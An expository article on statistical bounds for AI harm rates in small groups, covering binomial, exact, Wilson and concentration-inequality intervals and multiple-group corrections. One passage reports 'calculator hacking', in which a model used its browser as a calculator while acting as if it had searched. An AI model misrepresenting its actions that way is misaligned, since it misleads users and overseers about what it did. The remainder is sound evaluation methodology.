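# Sample size and concentration bounds for estimating harm rates in small groups

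## What a harm rate in a small group is, and how its uncertainty is stated

Developers estimate how often an AI system does harm by running it on many messages and having a grader, either a person or another model, label each response harmful or harmless. The fraction labeled harmful is an estimate of the system's harm rate. Many decisions depend on the rate in one group of users, such as teenagers, or one group of requests, such as messages about self-harm. Such groups often make up a small part of a system's traffic, so even a very large test may include only a few hundred cases from one of them.

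Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 100,000 messages drawn at random from real use. A grader marks 200 of the responses harmful, an overall rate of 0.2%. Only 300 of the messages come from teenagers, and the grader marks none of the responses to them harmful. The developer wants to know what it can conclude about the harm rate for teenagers.

Teenagers' harm rate could be above zero even though none of their 300 responses was harmful. If they had the same 0.2% rate as everyone else, each response would be harmless with probability 0.998, and all 300 would be harmless with probability 0.998³⁰⁰, or 55%. A rate of 0.5% would still produce no harmful responses 22% of the time, and a rate of 1%, five times the overall rate, would do so about 5% of the time. A rate of 5% would do so only about twice in ten million tests. The result is therefore strong evidence against a very high rate, but it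 barely distinguishes a group with the overall rate from one with two or three times that rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does the same calculation for StrongREJECT, a publicly available safety test of 313 prompts. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on that test 73% of the time.

### What the rate is a rate of

The harm rate of a group, written p, is the probability that a case picked at random from the group is harmful under a fixed grading rule. The rule labels each case either harmful or not harmful. A case is the unit the grader judges. Here it is a message and its response, but it could also be a conversation or a user, and the choice changes the harm rate. For example, if each message a teenager sends has an independent 0.2% chance of getting a harmful response, a teenager who sends 50 messages has a 9.5% chance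 of receiving at least one harmful response.

Kaur points out that the rate an evaluation observes depends on the model and on how testers elicit responses, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. For example, a stricter grader that flags borderline responses raises p without any change to the model.

The overall rate is an average of the group rates, each weighted by the group's share of the traffic, so it reveals little about a small group. A group with a 1% share and a 5% harm rate adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, to the overall rate. If everyone else has a rate of 0.2%, the overall rate is 0.248%. People in the group meet harm 25 times as often as the others, but the overall rate is only 0.048 percentage points higher than it would be if the group's rate were also 0.2%. In the opening example, the overall rate of 0.2% alone would allow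 a rate of 67% among teenagers, because all 200 harmful responses could have gone to the 300 teenagers.

The same counts yield several different rates. Take 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them from the group, with 50 harmful responses inside the group and 198 outside it:

| Rate | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, within the group | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| In the group and harmful, over all traffic | 50 of 100,000 | 0.05% |
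| Harmful, over all traffic | 248 of 100,000 | 0.248% |
| In the group, among harmful responses | 50 of 248 | 20% |

Members of a group care about the harm rate within the group, which is the 5% in the table. Published figures are often rates over all traffic, like the 0.05%, or measure something that is not in the table. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a self-harm figure for GPT-5.4 of 3.7 per 100,000 responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. It also reports that 1.3% of the model's responses were unsafe on the corresponding "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had drawn bad responses from earlier models. The 1.3% is not a rate within the group, because those prompts were selected for being hard, and an ordinary message about self-harm may be much easier to answer well. A problem can also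 appear in one figure and not the other. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% unsafe on the hard prompts and 11.4 per 100,000 in real traffic.

Converting 3.7 per 100,000 to a rate within the group requires dividing by the group's share of traffic. If messages about self-harm made up 0.05% of traffic, the rate among them could be as high as 7.4%. If they made up 0.5%, it could be no higher than 0.74%. The smaller share is close to what OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated for messages with signs of suicidal thinking, but that estimate used a different definition and came from an earlier period, so the 7.4% only illustrates how much the result depends on the share. The same announcement reports 91% compliance for a new model on more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, and an estimated 65% reduction in production responses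 that fell short. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult conversations do not represent average traffic, and the announcement does not give the starting rate for the 65% reduction. Readers therefore cannot work out from these numbers how often an ordinary message about self-harm received a bad response.

### The binomial count and its standard error

Let n be the number of cases from the group and K the number the grader marks harmful. If the cases are independent and each is harmful with probability p, then K follows the binomial distribution:

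P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are the harmful ones. The clean sheet above is the case k = 0, where the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ.

A case scores 1 if it is harmful, which has probability p, and 0 if it is not, so its mean score is p. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the mean squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The number of harmful cases, K, is the sum of the scores of all n cases. Means always add, and variances add when cases are independent, so K has mean np and variance np(1 − p). The estimated harm rate, K/n, therefore has a standard deviation, or standard error, of √(p(1 − p)/n).

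With 300 cases and a true harm rate of 1%, the expected count of harmful cases is 3, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The probability of a count of exactly 3 is only 23%. Even if the system doesn't change between tests, the count will be zero in about one test in twenty, and six or more in about one in twelve, which gives an estimated rate of 2% or higher.

The standard error depends on p, which is unknown, so the usual practice is to substitute the estimate K/n. The textbook 95% interval, known as the Wald interval, then extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. When K = 0, the estimated standard error is also 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. McGrath and Burke (2021) calculated in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* that, for a true rate of 0.1% and a sample of about 600, the 95% interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time. Nearly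 all of the misses come from samples with no events, which occur about 55% of the time.

### What 95% confidence promises

A confidence level describes the procedure used to compute an interval. Parker, Talih and colleagues (2023) explain in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* that if statisticians drew many samples and computed a 95% interval from each, they would expect 95% of the intervals to contain the true value. A safety test often needs only an upper bound. A 95% procedure for this assigns an upper bound to every possible count so that, whatever the true rate is, the bound falls below it in at most 5% of samples. For a count of 0 harms in a sample of 300, the bound is just under 1%, because at any higher rate a sample of that size would contain no harms less than 5% of the time.

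The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a bound at or above the true rate, not the probability that the teenagers' rate is below 1%. Suppose 1,000 groups each have 300 cases and a true rate of 1.5%. About 11 of them will have no harmful cases by luck, and the procedure will give each of those an upper bound of 1%, which is too low. The other 989 or so will have at least one harmful case and receive bounds above 1.5%, so the procedure is still right more than 95% of the time. Someone who looks only at the groups with no harmful cases, as readers of safety reports may well do, would see only wrong bounds. Calculating a probability for one particular group's rate also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

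The 5% also accounts only for chance in which messages were sampled, not for a grader that misses harmful responses or a sample that does not resemble the group. If the 300 messages were all homework questions, the bound would apply only to teenagers' homework questions. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the harm could come from a kind of input that almost never appears in the test but almost always appears in deployment. Without an assumption linking test inputs to deployment inputs, a test that finds no harm places no limit on the harm rate in deployment.

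### Absolute and relative error

An estimate has a small absolute error if it lies within a fixed distance of the true rate, say one percentage point. It has a small relative error if it lies within some fraction of the true rate, say half of it. For common outcomes the two demands are much alike. For rare ones they come apart, as the standard error for 300 cases shows:

| True rate | Expected harmful cases in 300 | Standard error, in points | Standard error as a fraction of the rate |
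|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 1.73 | 17% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 182% |

Going down the table, the absolute error shrinks while the relative error grows. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(np)), which for small p is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of harmful cases. Relative precision therefore depends on how many harmful cases turn up, and hardly at all on the number of harmless ones. A sample of 10,000 messages at a harm rate of 0.1% gives about the same relative precision as 100 messages at 10%.

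When the true harm rate is 0.1%, a margin of one percentage point allows any estimate from zero to 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate. McGrath and Burke accept a margin of five points for a rate of 10% but call it far too large for a rate near 0.1%. They recommend a margin between a tenth and a half of the rate.

Williams and colleagues reached a similar view in practice when they forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave and compared the forecasts with real traffic. They forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 responses and found 322. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 per 100,000 and found 35.2. The forecast for fabricated facts had a much larger absolute error, 195 per 100,000 against 34, but it was too low by a factor of 2.5, while the calculator hacking forecast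 was too low by a factor of 21. An error of 34 per 100,000 would pass almost any test that measures error in percentage points, yet anyone who relied on that forecast would have planned for far too few incidents.

A sample with no harmful cases cannot support a relative claim, because its lower limit is zero and the data cannot exclude a true rate a thousand times smaller than the upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a major limitation of exact binomial intervals for language models, because when the true rate is small, getting a lower limit above zero takes an exceedingly large sample. The 300 teenagers' messages give the developer only an upper bound.

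Under the rules that Parker and colleagues describe, the US National Center for Health Statistics generally suppresses a rate that is based on fewer than ten events, or whose 95% interval is wider than 160% of the estimate. For proportions, it checks both the absolute and the relative width of the interval. The ten-event rule would suppress the teenagers' figure. That seems the wrong policy for a safety test, where it can be useful to know that a rate is probably not above 1%, even if nobody can say whether it is 0.5% or 0.005%. But the rule is a good reminder not to report "0%" as if it were an estimate like any other.

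### A sample of 300, or a group of 300

"A group of a few hundred" can mean a sample of 300 from a much larger group, or a group that has only 300 members. Everything above assumed the larger group. When the sample is drawn without replacement and makes up a sizeable part of the group, the standard error is noticeably smaller than the binomial formula gives. For a sample of n from a group of N members, the binomial standard error is multiplied by √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

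Each case could instead be a user, counted as harmed if the system harmed them last month. For a sample of 300 from 30,000 users, correcting for sampling without replacement lowers the standard error by only half of one percent, so the correction is not worth making. For a sample of 300 from 1,000 users, it lowers the standard error by 16%. If 10 of those 1,000 users were harmed, a random sample of 300 would miss all ten 2.8% of the time, while the binomial formula gives 4.9%. Concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a sample average is far from the true average, also become tighter when sampling is without replacement. Freidling (2026), in *Randomization Inference with Concentration Inequalities*, credits Serfling with showing this in 1974 for Hoeffding's inequality, the best known of them.

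When n = N, the developer has checked all 300 members and the factor is zero. If the grader made no mistakes, the number harmed last month is known exactly and needs no interval.

Estimating next month's harm rate adds uncertainty, because the members will write new messages and the system, which picks its words partly at random, may answer even the old ones differently. Parker and colleagues describe similar uncertainty in birth and death statistics. They note that a complete register has no sampling error but that the number of events still varies by chance, so they treat it as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when events are rare. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address a parallel problem in AI testing in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST, the US standards agency, summarizes their work in *New Report*, which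 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for accuracy on the wider population must be wider, because they also account for which questions happened to be in the set.

Some statisticians distrust the imaginary larger population behind such intervals. Freidling repeats an example from work on American crime data: treating 340 million Americans as a draw from an infinite population is a reasonable approximation, but treating the 50 states as a draw from an infinite population of states seems far-fetched. A forecast for a chatbot with 300 users in some group can avoid imaginary users by assuming only that each real user has some chance of being harmed in a given month, and that this chance stays about the same. If the chance is 1% and users are independent of one another, the probability of a month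 with no harm is 4.9%, and the probability that at least one user is harmed in the month after it is 95%. The finite-group correction does not apply to that forecast, even if last month's count was complete.

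## Bounding the rate of one group

The upper bound of just under 1% for the teenagers comes from the binomial formula, which applies because each of their responses is either harmful or harmless. More general bounds hold for any score between 0 and 1, and some are simple enough to work out by hand. They are also wider, and for rare harm a bad one can be ten or more times as wide as a good one.

Below, δ is the probability of error that the developer accepts, usually 5%. A developer who needs only an upper bound can assign all of δ to it. An interval can miss the true rate at either end, so each end gets δ/2. Two-sided formulas therefore use ln(2/δ), which is 3.69 at 5%, while one-sided formulas use ln(1/δ), which is 3.00. All the bounds assume that the cases are independent and that the developer chose the sample size before seeing any results.

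### The exponential-moment argument

Let X be the score of one case, p its mean, and p̂ the average score of n cases. The general bounds all start from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has mean m reaches a or more with probability at most m/a. This bound is weak when applied directly to a count of harmful cases. If the expected count is 3, it only limits the probability of a count of 30 or more to at most 10%.

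The remedy, which the course notes *Concentration Inequalities* call the Chernoff method, is to apply Markov's inequality to an exponential of the total deviation. For any λ > 0,

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λnt) · (E[e^(λ(X − p))])ⁿ

The power of n comes from independence, since the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The inequality holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the value that minimizes the right-hand side. Hoeffding's, Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities differ only in how they bound the expectation on the right.

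For yes-or-no outcomes that expectation needs no bounding, because E[e^(λX)] is exactly 1 − p + pe^λ. Choosing the best λ then gives, for any a above p,

P(p̂ ≥ a) ≤ e^(−n·KL(a‖p)), where KL(a‖p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far apart the rates a and p are. The same formula bounds P(p̂ ≤ a) when a is below p. For a = 0, the bound is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the exact probability that a sample contains no harmful cases.

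The bound also covers graded scores between 0 and 1. Kakade's lecture notes, *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, show that on this range the curve e^(λx) lies below the straight line joining its values at x = 0 and x = 1, so E[e^(λX)] is at most 1 − p + pe^λ for any score with mean p. Yes-or-no outcomes reach this maximum, so they are the worst case among scores with the same mean.

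### Hoeffding's inequality

As a function of a, KL(a‖p) is zero at a = p and has zero slope there. Its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is never less than 4, because a(1 − a) is never more than 1/4. So KL(a‖p) is at least 2(a − p)², and the probability of a deviation of t or more in one direction is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ/2 and solving for t gives Hoeffding's half-width:

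t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The formula contains only n and δ, so a developer can calculate its value before running the test. That value is the same whether the harm rate turns out to be 50% or 0.01%.

With 10,000 cases the half-width is 1.36 percentage points. That is reasonable for a rate near 50%, where the textbook normal interval has a half-width of 0.98 points but no guarantee at finite sample sizes. For a rate of 1% it is much too wide. If the grader finds 100 harmful responses among the 10,000, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 2.36%, so it does not exclude a rate of almost zero. The interval is this wide because the derivation replaced the variance with 1/4, its largest possible value, when the true variance at a 1% rate is 0.0099.

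### Bennett's inequality and its Bernstein form

Bennett's inequality keeps the variance, σ². Its derivation uses the fact that (e^y − y − 1)/y² increases with y. A score can exceed its mean by at most 1, so λ(X − p) is at most λ, and therefore

e^(λ(X − p)) ≤ 1 + λ(X − p) + (X − p)²(e^λ − λ − 1)

On averaging, the middle term vanishes and (X − p)² becomes σ². The expectation is then at most 1 + σ²(e^λ − λ − 1), which is at most e^(σ²(e^λ − λ − 1)). The best choice of λ is ln(1 + t/σ²), and it gives

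P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nσ² h(t/σ²)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

The same bound holds for deviations below the mean. *A Bennett Inequality for the Missing Mass* (Yari Saeed Khanloo, 2015) restates George Bennett's 1962 theorem for independent variables that may have different distributions, with their average variance in place of σ². A fixed set of prompts therefore satisfies the conditions even if some are much riskier than others, as long as the responses are independent.

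When u is small, h(u) is close to u²/2, and the bound is close to exp(−nt²/(2σ²)), which has the same exponent as a normal curve. When u is large, h(u) is close to u(ln u − 1), and the bound falls much more slowly, roughly as an exponential of t instead of t². The tail of a Poisson count behaves the same way, and nσ²h(t/σ²) is exactly the exponent that the Chernoff method gives for a Poisson count with mean nσ².

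For rare harm, σ² is almost equal to p, so u = t/σ² is roughly the relative error. The Gaussian regime covers estimates that are off by a small fraction of the rate, and the Poisson regime covers estimates several times too high. With 1,000 cases and a true rate of 0.1%, the expected number of harmful cases is one. The probability of ten or more is about 1 in 9 million, and Bennett's bound is 1 in 1.2 million. The Gaussian expression gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, too small by a factor of about forty billion.

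Bennett's inequality has no simple solution for t, so people often use a slightly weaker form known as Bernstein's inequality. Expanding e^λ as a series shows that, for λ between 0 and 3,

e^λ − λ − 1 ≤ λ²/(2(1 − λ/3))

With this in the exponent, a failure probability of δ/2 on each side and L = ln(2/δ), the deviation is at most

t = L/(nλ) + σ²λ/(2(1 − λ/3))

Now let g = λ/(1 − λ/3), so that 1/λ = 1/g + 1/3. The expression becomes L/(ng) + σ²g/2 + L/(3n). Only the first two terms depend on g. Their product does not, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, and that smallest sum is √(2σ²L/n). The result is

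t = √(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n)

Kakade solves for t a little more loosely in his notes and gets 2L/(3n) for the last term. Maurer and Pontil (2009) state the sharper version for one side in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*.

The first term is the standard error multiplied by √(2L), which is 2.72 at 95% confidence, compared with 1.96 for the normal interval. The second term, 1.23/n at the same confidence, accounts for the jumps in the average as harmful cases are added. Each case moves the average by 1/n, so the term is slightly larger than the effect of one case. It shrinks faster than the first term as n grows, and is larger only when nσ², roughly the expected number of harmful cases, is below about 0.2.

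For n = 10,000 and p = 1%, the first term is 0.270 percentage points and the second is 0.012, so the half-width is 0.28 points, compared with 1.36 under Hoeffding's inequality. The developer would need about 231,000 cases to reach ±0.28 points with Hoeffding's inequality.

### When the variance is unknown

The calculation above used σ² = 0.0099, the variance at a true rate of 1%, but the developer doesn't know the true rate.

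Substituting the worst-case variance, 1/4, into Bennett's inequality is safe but gives no improvement over Hoeffding's. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compare bounds for estimating the transition probabilities of an unknown random system, and conclude that Bennett's inequality with this variance is worse than Hoeffding's at any confidence level people would use. It is no better at any other level. The second derivative of h is 1/(1 + u), which is at most 1, so h(u) ≤ u²/2. With σ² = 1/4, Bennett's exponent (n/4)h(4t) is therefore at most 2nt², which is Hoeffding's exponent.

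For yes-or-no outcomes, the developer can do better by solving Bernstein's inequality for p, which is the only unknown because the variance is p(1 − p). The interval is the set of rates that the inequality does not rule out. For 100 harmful cases in 10,000, it runs from 0.75% to 1.32%.

Graded scores have no such formula, because two sets of scores with the same mean can have very different variances. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound uses the sample variance V instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample average by no more than

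√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The 7/3 is the sum of 1/3, which comes from Bernstein's inequality, and 2, which allows for the chance that the sample variance is too low. Maurer and Pontil prove that, except with a chosen probability of error, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most √(2L/(n − 1)), where L is the logarithm of one over that probability. The first term of Bernstein's inequality multiplies the standard deviation by √(2L/n), so the correction adds at most 2L/(n − 1). The statements about the mean and the variance could each fail, so each gets half of δ, and even this one-sided bound has ln(2/δ) in it.

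For a sample with 100 harmful cases in 10,000, the two-sided empirical Bernstein bound has a half-width of 0.38 percentage points, about a third wider than with a known variance. The proportional increase is larger when harm is rarer. The second term of Bernstein's inequality hardly ever matters, but the second term of the empirical bound exceeds the first until the sample contains about ten harmful cases. With no harmful cases, the sample variance V is zero and the upper bound is 8.6/(n − 1). This is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality once n passes about 50, but it is almost three times the exact bound.

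Freidling proves a sharper version that handles the mean and the variance in a single step. Its last term is ln(2/δ)/(n − 1) for scores between 0 and 1, and its first term grows only negligibly in large samples. For the same 100 in 10,000, the half-width drops to 0.31 points, so not knowing the variance now widens the interval very little.

### The exact binomial bound

With yes-or-no outcomes, the developer knows the whole distribution of the count apart from p, so no approximating inequality is necessary. The exact upper bound after k harmful cases in n is the rate U at which a count of k or fewer would have probability exactly δ:

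Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, with the sum running from i = 0 to k

Clopper and Pearson developed this method. U equals the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any spreadsheet can compute. For a two-sided interval, the developer replaces δ with δ/2 in the upper limit and sets the lower limit to the rate at which a count of k or more has probability δ/2.

To prove the guarantee, suppose the true rate is p. The bound falls below p only if the observed count k is so low that P(K ≤ k) is less than δ at rate p. Let k* be the largest such count. The bound fails only when K is at most k*, which has probability less than δ by the choice of k*.

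When k = 0 only one term remains, (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

When none of n prompts produces a harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is slightly below 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is 2.996. Kaur credits this approximation, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57% for no harmful outputs in 520 prompts and 0.14% for none in 2,100.

Similar rules hold for other small counts. The upper bound is about 4.74/n after one harmful case, 6.30/n after two, 7.75/n after three and 17.0/n after ten. A developer who finds ten harmful responses in 10,000 can report an estimate of 0.10% and an upper bound of 0.17%.

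*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the zero-event formula to bound how often a detector of machine-written text raises a false alert on a human's document. To push the bound below 0.1%, an audit needs at least 2,995 documents with no false alerts. The paper adds three warnings that also apply to harm rates. The bound is not a prediction that the next audit will also be clean. An auditor who decides when to stop by watching the results needs a different procedure. Documents that share an author or descend from the same prompt may not be independent, and the formula does not apply if they aren't.

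### The normal interval and Wilson's repair

The Wald interval, the usual normal interval, fails for rare events even when the sample contains some of them. If harmful cases are underrepresented in the sample, the estimate is too low and the margin is too narrow, and both errors lower the interval's upper limit.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give an example with a true rate of 0.5%. The nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time at a sample size of 591, but only 79.2% of the time at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one event, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their Wald interval has an upper limit of about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% when n = 591 and just below it when n = 592. The exact two-sided interval after one event has an upper limit of about 5.6/n.

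Textbooks often say that the normal interval is safe once the expected numbers of events and non-events are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that even in very large samples, coverage (the fraction of samples whose interval contains the true rate) can fall to 87.5% or lower with a threshold of 5, and to 92.6% or lower with a threshold of 10.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the estimate. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose solutions are

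[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With no harmful cases the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/n, and no longer collapses to a point.

Recent work on language models mostly favours Wilson's interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that, with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, so very few were near either end, and the result understates how poorly normal intervals perform for rare harms. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one and call the exact interval too wide in practice. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson's interval for AI agents that testers run only a few times on each task, and *Maintaining Benchmarks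 Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of its rates are close to zero.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader comparison, with true rates from 2% to 98% and samples of 100 or fewer:

| Nominal 95% interval | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
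| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data many times, did no better than Wald intervals, with an average coverage of 82.5%. A bootstrap cannot help when the sample has no harmful cases, because every resample will have none either.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, whose average coverage is closest to 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found much the same pattern. Wilson's coverage fell as low as 89%, while the exact interval's was almost always above 95%, though the exact interval was modestly wider. The paper treats the choice among the non-Wald intervals as largely a matter of taste.

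### Which bound to use

The choice of interval matters more when a safety claim concerns a rare harm. Wilson's interval is designed for 95% coverage on average over possible rates, and its coverage is worst where harm is rarest. Brown and colleagues, who recommend it for samples of 40 or fewer, note that its coverage drops sharply when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. Suppose the true rate is 0.0017% and the developer samples 10,000 cases. The sample will contain at least one harmful case about 16% of the time. Whenever it does, the interval's lower limit will be above the true rate, so the interval covers the true rate only 84% of the time.

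The one-sided Wilson upper bound can be too low too often, which is the more serious error when estimating harm. After a sample with no harmful cases, the 95% bound is about 2.71/n, compared with 3.00/n for the exact bound. If the true rate is 2.75/n, 6.4% of samples have no harmful cases, and each of those gives a bound below the true rate. A 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time.

When a sample of n cases contains no harmful ones, no rule that keeps the guarantee can give an upper bound below the exact one, 1 − δ^(1/n). If a rule gave a smaller upper bound, then for any true rate between the two bounds, the probability of a sample with no harmful cases would exceed δ, and the smaller bound would be wrong every time one occurred. The complaint that the exact bound is too wide therefore doesn't hold for these samples, though for other counts of harmful cases the exact bound is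 somewhat wider than it needs to be.

Meggendorfer and colleagues needed coverage of at least 1 − δ at every possible rate, so they rejected the Wald and plain Wilson intervals. They kept Hoeffding's interval, the exact interval, and a Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which widens it to account for counts being whole numbers. The exact interval was narrower than the corrected Wilson interval for rates near 0 or 1.

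The table shows the results of the methods for two samples of 10,000. The middle column gives two-sided 95% intervals, and the last gives 95% upper bounds.

| Method | 100 harmful cases | No harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 to 2.358% | 1.224% |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | 0.620% to 1.380% | 0.086% |
| Empirical Bernstein (Freidling) | 0.693% to 1.307% | 0.037% |
| Bernstein, solved for p | 0.753% to 1.323% | 0.079% |
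| Relative-entropy Chernoff | 0.753% to 1.295% | 0.030% |
| Exact binomial | 0.814% to 1.215% | 0.030% |
| Wilson | 0.823% to 1.215% | 0.027% |
| Wald | 0.805% to 1.195% | 0% |

Freidling's theorem is two-sided, so its entry in the last column is the upper end of a 95% interval. With 100 harmful cases, the exact, Wilson and Wald intervals are nearly the same, and any of them would do. With no harmful cases, the valid upper bounds range from 0.030% for the exact method to 1.224% for Hoeffding's inequality, a factor of 41. For independent yes-or-no outcomes, the exact bound is the best one to report because it is the narrowest with guaranteed coverage and takes no more effort than the others.

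The general inequalities are still necessary when outcomes aren't yes or no. Suppose the grader scores severity from 0 to 1, and 5% of 10,000 responses score 0.2 while the rest score 0. The average severity is 0.01, the same as when 1% of responses score 1, but the variance is 0.0019 instead of 0.0099. The exact method doesn't apply because these scores don't give a binomial count. Freidling's bound gives a half-width of 0.0016, smaller than the roughly 0.0020 of the exact interval for 100 harmful cases in 10,000, because the scores vary less. For such scores, Arawjo recommends an approximate t-interval computed on a transformed scale. It is narrower in small samples, and in simulations its coverage averaged 95.1% but fell to 90.4% in the worst setting. The coverage of the ordinary t-interval fell to 37.6%.

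A developer who samples some kinds of message more heavily than others must weight the results to recover the group's rate, and a weighted sum of harmful cases is not binomial. Freidling restates Hoeffding's inequality for terms with different ranges, in which the half-width is proportional to the root mean square of the ranges. If half the cases have weight 0.2 and half have weight 1.8, averaging 1, the half-width is 28% larger than with equal weights. In the empirical Bernstein bounds, the largest range multiplies the final term, so a few cases with very large weights can make the bound too wide to be useful even when most weights are small.

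The simple formulas are also easier to use in proofs and in planning. Hoeffding's inequality rearranges to n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²), whereas Meggendorfer and colleagues have to search numerically for the sample size that makes an exact interval narrow enough. Under this formula, halving the half-width t takes four times as many cases, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% takes only about 62% more. Because n grows so slowly as δ shrinks, many groups can be bounded at once with only a modest increase in the cases needed for each.

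## Bounding the rates of many groups at once

A safety report usually covers more groups than teenagers. Suppose it gives a 95% upper bound for each of 100 groups. If the groups are independent and each bound has a 5% chance of falling below the true rate, about five bounds will be too low, and the chance that all 100 hold is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Readers can't tell which ones are too low. To claim that no group's harm rate exceeds its bound, the developer needs simultaneous bounds, which all hold at once with 95% confidence.

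### The union bound

The simplest way to get simultaneous bounds is the union bound: the probability that at least one of K statements is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities. To prove it, let N be the number of wrong statements. N is at least 1 whenever any statement is wrong, so the probability of at least one error is at most the mean of N. That mean is the sum of the error probabilities, because means always add. The proof does not assume independence, so the groups may overlap. For example, a teenager's message about self-harm can count toward the group for teenagers, the group for self-harm and the group for both combined.

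The developer therefore gives each of the K groups an error probability of δ/K, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction, so the total error probability is at most δ. The single-group formulas still apply, with δ/K in place of δ. In two-sided bounds ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2K/δ), so Hoeffding's half-width for a group with n cases is √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)). If a group has no harmful cases among its n, the exact upper bound becomes 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n), or about ln(K/δ)/n. *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* (Cousins, 2022) splits δ in the same way to estimate the average loss of several groups with different sample sizes.

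Multiplying the number of groups, K, by ten adds only 2.3 to ln(K/δ). The table gives simultaneous 95% upper bounds for groups with no harmful cases, first with 300 cases in every group and then with a fixed total of 100,000 cases divided equally among the groups.

| Groups (K) | ln(K/δ) | Bound with 300 cases each | Cases each, from 100,000 | Bound with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.99% | 100,000 | 0.003% |
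| 10 | 5.3 | 1.75% | 10,000 | 0.053% |
| 100 | 7.6 | 2.50% | 1,000 | 0.76% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.25% | 100 | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 3.99% | 10 | 70% |

With 300 clean cases in every group, going from one group to 10,000 makes the bound four times as high. If the groups are independent, almost all of that increase is necessary. For example, if each of 100 independent bounds fails with probability 0.05%, the probability that at least one fails is 4.88%, only slightly less than the 5% given by the union bound.

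The union bound is looser when the statements nearly repeat each other. If a developer bounded the same group 100 times under different names, the union bound would correct for 100 groups when correcting for one would be enough. Cousins makes this point about scoring many candidate models on the same data, where he calls the union bound's logarithm loose. He replaces it with Rademacher averages, which measure how well the best candidate can match random plus and minus signs attached to the cases. Similar candidates match much the same signs, so adding more of them loosens the bound only a little.

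### Crossing attributes

The last two columns of the table show the effect of repeatedly dividing one sample. Dividing it by ten topics gives groups of 10,000 messages. Dividing it further by ten languages, ten age bands and ten countries gives 10,000 groups of ten messages each. The logarithm little more than doubles, but the bound rises from 0.053% to 70%, mostly because the groups are smaller. Even without the correction, ten clean cases would give an upper bound of 26% for a single group.

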